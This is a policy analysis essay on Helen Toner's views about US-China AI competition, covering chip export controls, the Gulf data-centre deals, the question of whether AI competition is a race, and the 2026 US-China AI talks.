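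Without TSMC, Huawei depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which Toner said in January 2025 was about two generations behind. The Biden administration had just issued rules against front companies. McGuire says the government did not fully enforce the rules and had to reimpose them in November 2026, nearly two years after Toner asked for a focus on enforcement.

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. He cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. But according to Brussels Report, American officials concluded that Huawei could make a few million Ascend 910C chips in 2026, after earlier estimating 200,000 for 2025.

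Feith's source estimated that American production was equivalent to about 6.9 million Nvidia B300 chips. If Huawei made three million chips, each with an eighth to a fifth of the power of a B300, its output would be only roughly 5% to 9% of the American total. Toner's point about capacity therefore holds even under the high estimate, although the estimate for Huawei rose very quickly.

### Renting instead of selling

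CNAS and the researcher Lennart Heim have argued that American companies should rent out compute instead of selling chips, because they could then cut off a dangerous customer. Toner called the argument "pretty good". Renting suits a government that wants revenue and thinks it can monitor how customers use the chips. A government that mainly wants revenue would allow sales, and one that wants to deny China as much compute as possible would allow neither.

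Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, objected that even allies would feel vulnerable if Washington could switch off their compute, and that they might turn to Chinese suppliers. Toner did not know how many would, or whether their business would help China much.

Chinese companies were already renting American chips in data centres abroad, where Washington had little control. The best-known supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. McGuire writes that Megaspeed had no customers and almost no money when it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after Washington blocked chip sales to companies headquartered in China. It then won Alibaba as a major customer and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, which it could do without a licence because it was officially a Singaporean company.

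After the case became a scandal in November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. When senators asked him in December how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, he gave no clear answer.

On 16 November the US government barred China from renting large quantities of the chips it may not buy, rather than allowing supervised renting. Toner had made monitoring a condition of renting, and that monitoring had plainly been missing. The same rule requires licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

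### The Gulf deals

In 2025 the Trump administration approved large data centres in the Gulf with Nvidia chips. Toner saw a natural trade, because the United States had the chips but struggled with permits and electricity, while the Gulf states had land and energy. She had heard people compare such data centres to American military bases. She thought there might be few drawbacks if the United States fully owned and controlled the data centres.

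Toner worried that the Gulf governments would get control of the chips or the right to use them. These governments are autocracies, and they have close ties to China, which might gain access to the hardware. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) scores about 18 out of 100 on Freedom House's index and bans political parties. OpenAI had promoted its Emirati project as good for democracy, which looked "cynical" to her. She asked why giving a world-class supercomputer to that government was better than giving one to China's.

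Companies replied that China would otherwise make the same offer. Toner dismissed this because the UAE was reportedly due to receive hundreds of thousands of next-generation Nvidia chips, while China could not meet its own demand. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* was more cautious, warning that China's progress might be reducing the time available for such partnerships.

The projects then ran into trouble as chip exports stalled and Iranian attacks made construction dangerous, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. On 14 July 2026 the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on advanced chip exports to the UAE, which put the country in the same category as long-standing NATO allies. Without a licence requirement, Washington has fewer ways to set the conditions on ownership and use that mattered most to Toner.

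The economic case is also less clear than she suggested. Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranked the United States and the UAE as the most competitive places to build data centres, largely because major projects move fastest there. Permitting is slower in most other countries than in the United States. An 18-month delay caused by war would drop the UAE to fourth.

### Retaliation

Some critics argue that the controls feed Chinese hostility. Toner replies that by 2015 Beijing already assumed that Washington would cut off its access to technology and that it needed its own supply. American action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei during Trump's first term confirmed this. She accepts that the chip controls had some further effect, but says China's initial reaction was not very retaliatory.

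That description fits 2022 but not the years that followed. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* records that China began requiring licenses to export gallium, germanium and other materials in 2023. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, China restricted exports of several rare earths, which manufacturers need for many products. In May, after Washington clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend chips, China stopped rare earth exports entirely. The tariffs started this round of restrictions, so chip controls do not explain all of it. But Bresnick thinks the rare earth controls frightened Washington into softening its technology policy.

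### Whether the controls help Chinese chipmakers

Supporters of tighter controls think Toner is too hesitant. Alperovitch told a House committee in April 2026 that compute was the "binding constraint" on China, more than talent, data or money. If so, every licence and loophole helps China significantly. However, Chinese models are only months behind American ones despite a large gap in compute, so compute can't be the only factor. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Supporters can answer that China would be even closer without the controls.

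On the other side, CSIS's *Export Controls* says the controls led China to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws a similar warning from CoCom, the system that restricted Western exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's growing list of restricted goods weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. This history supports Toner's preference for a few strong chokepoints over a long list of controls.

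Toner says that how much the controls have boosted companies such as Huawei and SMIC is an empirical question, and that she has not seen a good answer to it. Opponents of the controls assume the boost is large. Supporters point out that Beijing was already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the industry and struggling. Huawei's rising output does not settle the question, because nobody knows how much it would have produced without the controls.

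*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese firms under different export policies. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent compute through big American cloud companies, the American advantage peaks at seven times in 2027. By 2030 it falls to five times if Chinese chip production grows slowly and three times if it grows quickly. With strict enforcement and no H200 sales, the advantage is 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly and five times if it grows quickly.

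For any given rate of Chinese growth, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. But if the critics are right that strict controls cause fast Chinese growth and looser ones keep it slow, the United States has a fivefold lead in 2030 under either policy. The only benefit of strict controls would then be a larger lead in the years before 2030.

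## 2025 to 2026: whether there is a race, and whether the two governments can talk

A lead in compute or models matters most if the contest has an end, and Toner doubts that it does. In her September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, she was "perfectly happy" to say that the United States competes with China on AI, but she objected to the word "race" because it implies a finish line.

### The finish line

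Toner thought competition in AI could have a finish line if AI systems became able to improve themselves or design their successors. Each improvement could then speed up the next, and a company that reached this point slightly before its rivals might pull away for good. But she didn't think it was "at all clear" that this would happen. AI might instead keep improving and spread gradually through many applications. Competition would then continue without a final winner, and being "a hair ahead" on a particular day wouldn't be decisive.

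The distinction matters because people use the race to justify taking risks. A company that skips a month of safety testing may gain a month on its rivals. That month could be decisive if there is a finish line, but otherwise the company has exposed everyone to danger for an advantage that soon disappears. Toner called it "a pretty risky proposition" to treat AI as obviously winner-take-all.

This argument weakens the case for certainty but does not rule out a race. Someone who sees a one-in-five chance of a finish line could still let that possibility guide policy, because so much would depend on crossing it first.

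Toner has another reason to expect slower progress. She told ChinaTalk that AI might stay "jagged", very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, an idea she credits to the professor Ethan Mollick. If so, AI is unlikely to take over a whole complex job, and an automated researcher that makes ten years of progress in six months is also less likely, though she didn't exclude it. One cause of jaggedness is that models often lack context. A programmer can paste the relevant code into a model, but most jobs depend on knowledge scattered around an organisation. Missing context is less of an obstacle to automating AI research, since so much of that work is programming.

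### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Evidence from two companies in late 2026 is mixed. The independent evaluator METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

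Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Yet The News International (November 2026) quoted Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

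Even the twofold speed-up METR estimated is far from a finish line, since ten years of progress in six months would require a twentyfold speed-up. A single doubling also doesn't mean that progress will keep accelerating.

A doubling could still change the competition. Suppose a Chinese company is three months behind and keeps its old pace, while an American company doubles its own. After a year, the Chinese company would be seven and a half months behind, and the lag would keep growing by half a month every month. Public models show no such widening so far, since Raschka put the lag at about three months in December 2026. But the speed-up is recent, and companies may have stronger unreleased models. Chinese companies can also use AI in their own research and learn from American models.

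AI therefore seems to be speeding up research in at least one company, which makes Toner's condition more plausible than it was when she gave the interview. Nobody has yet shown that the speed-up produces a lead that rivals can't close.

Even a lead in software might not be decisive. Toner told 80,000 Hours that successful AI could set off an "industrial explosion", a rapid expansion of power plants, data centres and robot factories. She thought China was "really well poised" to benefit from one. If one country built self-improving AI first, its rival could still be better at using AI to expand industry.

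### Stolen models

Rob Wiblin asked Toner whether the United States was on track to stop China from stealing its best models at the last minute. She answered "No," saying that it is very hard to protect any file, including a model's parameters, from a capable state. Her best hope was that Beijing would think the best open models were close enough to the best closed ones that theft wasn't worth the trouble.

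Toner still wanted better security, because measures that fail against China might stop North Korea, a terrorist group, or a disaffected young person using a future chatbot to carry out a cyberattack.

Theft weakens the case for hurrying, because if the United States takes risks to build a model first and China soon copies it, the United States gains only a short-lived advantage. Wiblin pointed out that compute would still matter, because a country with few chips can't run a stolen model at scale. Toner added that a country may also need a lot of compute to build the next model. She cited *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress in which China steals a leading model but makes less progress with it because it has fewer chips.

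This reply is a better argument for limiting China's compute than for moving fast. An American advantage in chips would survive the theft of a model, but a lead of a few months in training might not. Toner did not think the risk of theft was a decisive argument against trying to have the best models, but she thought it should "temper" the case for moving fast.

### Amodei's case for a lead

The main opposing view comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argued that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, because autocracies could use it to repress their own people and dominate other countries. He proposed an "entente" of democracies that would scale up AI quickly, secure its supply chain, and deny or delay rivals' access to chips and the machines that make them. The entente would use AI to gain military superiority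 and share AI's benefits with countries that supported the coalition.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei wrote that an American lead might not last, but that it could become durable because AI can help build better AI. He also worried that if both countries had equally powerful systems, China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and combine them with its larger industrial base.

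Toner and Amodei agree that self-improving AI could produce a lasting lead. Toner warns against taking risks for a lasting lead that may not be possible, while Amodei fears what an autocracy would do if it gained one first. Moving slowly is also risky, so Toner's argument can't settle how fast to go without some estimate of how dangerous it is to rush.

In practice they are closer than this suggests. Amodei wants to restrict China's chips, which does not require any American company to skip a safety test. The conflict is over his call to scale up quickly, and he has since put some limits on that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, nearly half of the three-month lag, to improve security and alignment.

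### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

In 2025 Eric Schmidt and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, argued in separate articles that the United States was wrong to fixate on AGI while China sensibly concentrated on applications. Two of Toner's colleagues at CSET, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, replied that China was pursuing both, and Toner agreed. Beijing's "AI Plus" plan promotes AI in sectors such as manufacturing and healthcare, and the government still emphasises AGI.

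The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, makes it hard to tell how much Beijing cares about AGI, because it also means general-purpose AI, which can describe an ordinary chatbot. A document that seems to announce a national push for human-level AI may only call for more versatile software. But Chinese writers sometimes use the English letters "AGI" or refer to superintelligence, so translation does not explain every apparent reference to human-level AI.

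Toner doubted that China's leaders believed AGI was coming soon, would change everything and required enormous amounts of compute. She had seen no evidence that they were pursuing AGI the way the leading American companies and DeepSeek were. The American government did not seem convinced either, and she thought both governments might have good reasons.

American policy in 2025 fits her description. Wiblin noted that the Trump administration was discouraging skilled immigrants and hampering renewable energy, which a government set on winning a race would be unlikely to do. Toner attributed this to factions with different priorities. She said that deterring skilled immigrants and cutting science funding were among the most damaging things the administration had done to American competitiveness.

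If Toner is right about Beijing, the companies are racing more than the governments are. That could change quickly, because Chinese officials can also read METR's findings.

### A rivalry that was "never about AI"

Toner told ChinaTalk that when she entered the field, around 2017, AI researchers gave technical reasons why AI was not a race with China. American security officials considered those reasons irrelevant because they had made competition with China their organising principle, and AI was one part of it. "The competition was never about AI," she said. It follows that a better understanding of AI would not end the rivalry, and that the rivalry could cool for reasons unrelated to AI.

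Toner had long expected China's ageing population and economic problems to soften Washington's attitude toward the country, perhaps in the 2030s. By 2025 she thought this might happen sooner, because Trump was unpredictable, his supporters were increasingly isolationist, and his allies in the technology industry wanted to sell to China. She told 80,000 Hours that Washington's mood had softened over the previous three to six months. She welcomed the change because the debate had narrowed to hawks against doves, with few people exploring the options in between.

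Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, doubted that the rivalry would fade. He argued that American firms will demand protection once Chinese electric cars or Huawei chips threaten them at home. Toner named Chinese open models as one of the biggest threats to American AI companies' market share, which supports his point.

Relations did warm in 2026, but for political reasons. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi had met three times by November and expected to meet again in December. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A friendship between two leaders is a weaker basis for a lasting thaw than the demographic decline Toner had in mind.

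### Why the governments were not talking in 2025

The US and Chinese governments had very little official dialogue on AI in 2025. Official dialogue is called "track one" to distinguish it from meetings of scholars or former officials. Toner gave several reasons why there was so little of it.

The governments had not agreed on a problem to discuss. Many AI safety researchers wanted talks on avoiding a race to superintelligence, but officials did not agree on whether anyone could build it, how soon, or who would benefit. In the summer of 2025 Toner spent five days in Shanghai for the World AI Conference, her first visit to China in years. She found similar disagreement outside government at a Chatham House discussion around that time, where the Chinese organisers could not agree among themselves whether to focus on superintelligence or to include broader questions of development.

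Beijing also used dialogue as a bargaining chip. Toner said that the United States usually wanted talks more and that China knew it, so China would break them off when angry and expect something in return for resuming them. She recalled that nearly all talks had stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Washington was reluctant to make concessions to get talks that were supposed to benefit both sides.

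American diplomats also remembered 2015, when Xi promised Barack Obama that China would stop stealing trade secrets from American companies for commercial gain. Toner says the consensus is that the theft resumed within months. Many of the officials who now work on AI used to work on cybersecurity, so they remember the episode well.

The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. The United States sent some of its best AI policy experts, while China sent diplomats who specialised in the United States and knew almost nothing about AI. Toner thought the talks had not gone terribly but were not a good start. She suspected that Beijing partly wanted to be seen as America's equal, a motive that does little to reduce risk. When Wiblin asked whether China was mostly to blame for the lack of talks, she said there was "plenty of fault on China".

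The one result that year came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The talks of 2026

The change began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He and Xi discussed AI regulation and agreed to start intergovernmental talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and described the strategic competition as unchanged. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more hopeful, saying the meeting had made discussion of AI more pragmatic. Both sides remained suspicious. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) described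 a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

Some of the Chinese commentary that followed fits Toner's account of Beijing's motives. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that state media and commentators were saying that Washington had asked for the coming talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, led the American side in talks on the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington. He had told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). At the talks, the two sides proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026).

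Trump and Xi approved the idea at the summit. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) added that they would speed up work on military crisis communications. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

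The White House said both governments had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but their official texts used different names. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" from the American text and "AI Dialogue" from the Chinese one. The American name could easily mislead, because the dialogue covers AI in general and the name does not mean that either government expects superintelligence soon.

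Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported that in September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Bessent announced the main result on AI the next day, saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Only the first statement would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target. In Xinhua's *Xi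 meets Trump* (2026), Xi called more generally for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

### How the obstacles look now

The 2026 talks partly avoided Toner's first obstacle, because two governments can agree to warn each other about a dangerous incident without agreeing on whether superintelligence is possible. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) argues that the two countries aren't ready to slow down but still have plenty to discuss, and the talks support this. Bessent took a similar view after Shenzhen. He wanted American companies to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and he saw no conflict between that and the military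 agreement.

The lesson of 2015 still applies to the military promise. Either side could break it without the other knowing, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a person or a program chose a target. The incident channel depends less on trust, because it only has to work when both governments want to use it. However, a government may prefer to hide an embarrassing accident.

It is too early to say whether Beijing will treat the new dialogue more seriously than it treated Geneva. AI shared the September agenda with trade, and a finance minister led the American delegation, so both sides could now be sending people who know little about AI. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) shows that Beijing at least welcomed the dialogue in public.

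The talks also still depend on the wider US-China relationship, as Toner warned. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the tariff cuts were still unfinished when Trump and Xi left Shenzhen. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip restrictions and political changes in Washington as further threats. If relations break down again, Beijing could suspend the AI dialogue as it has suspended others.
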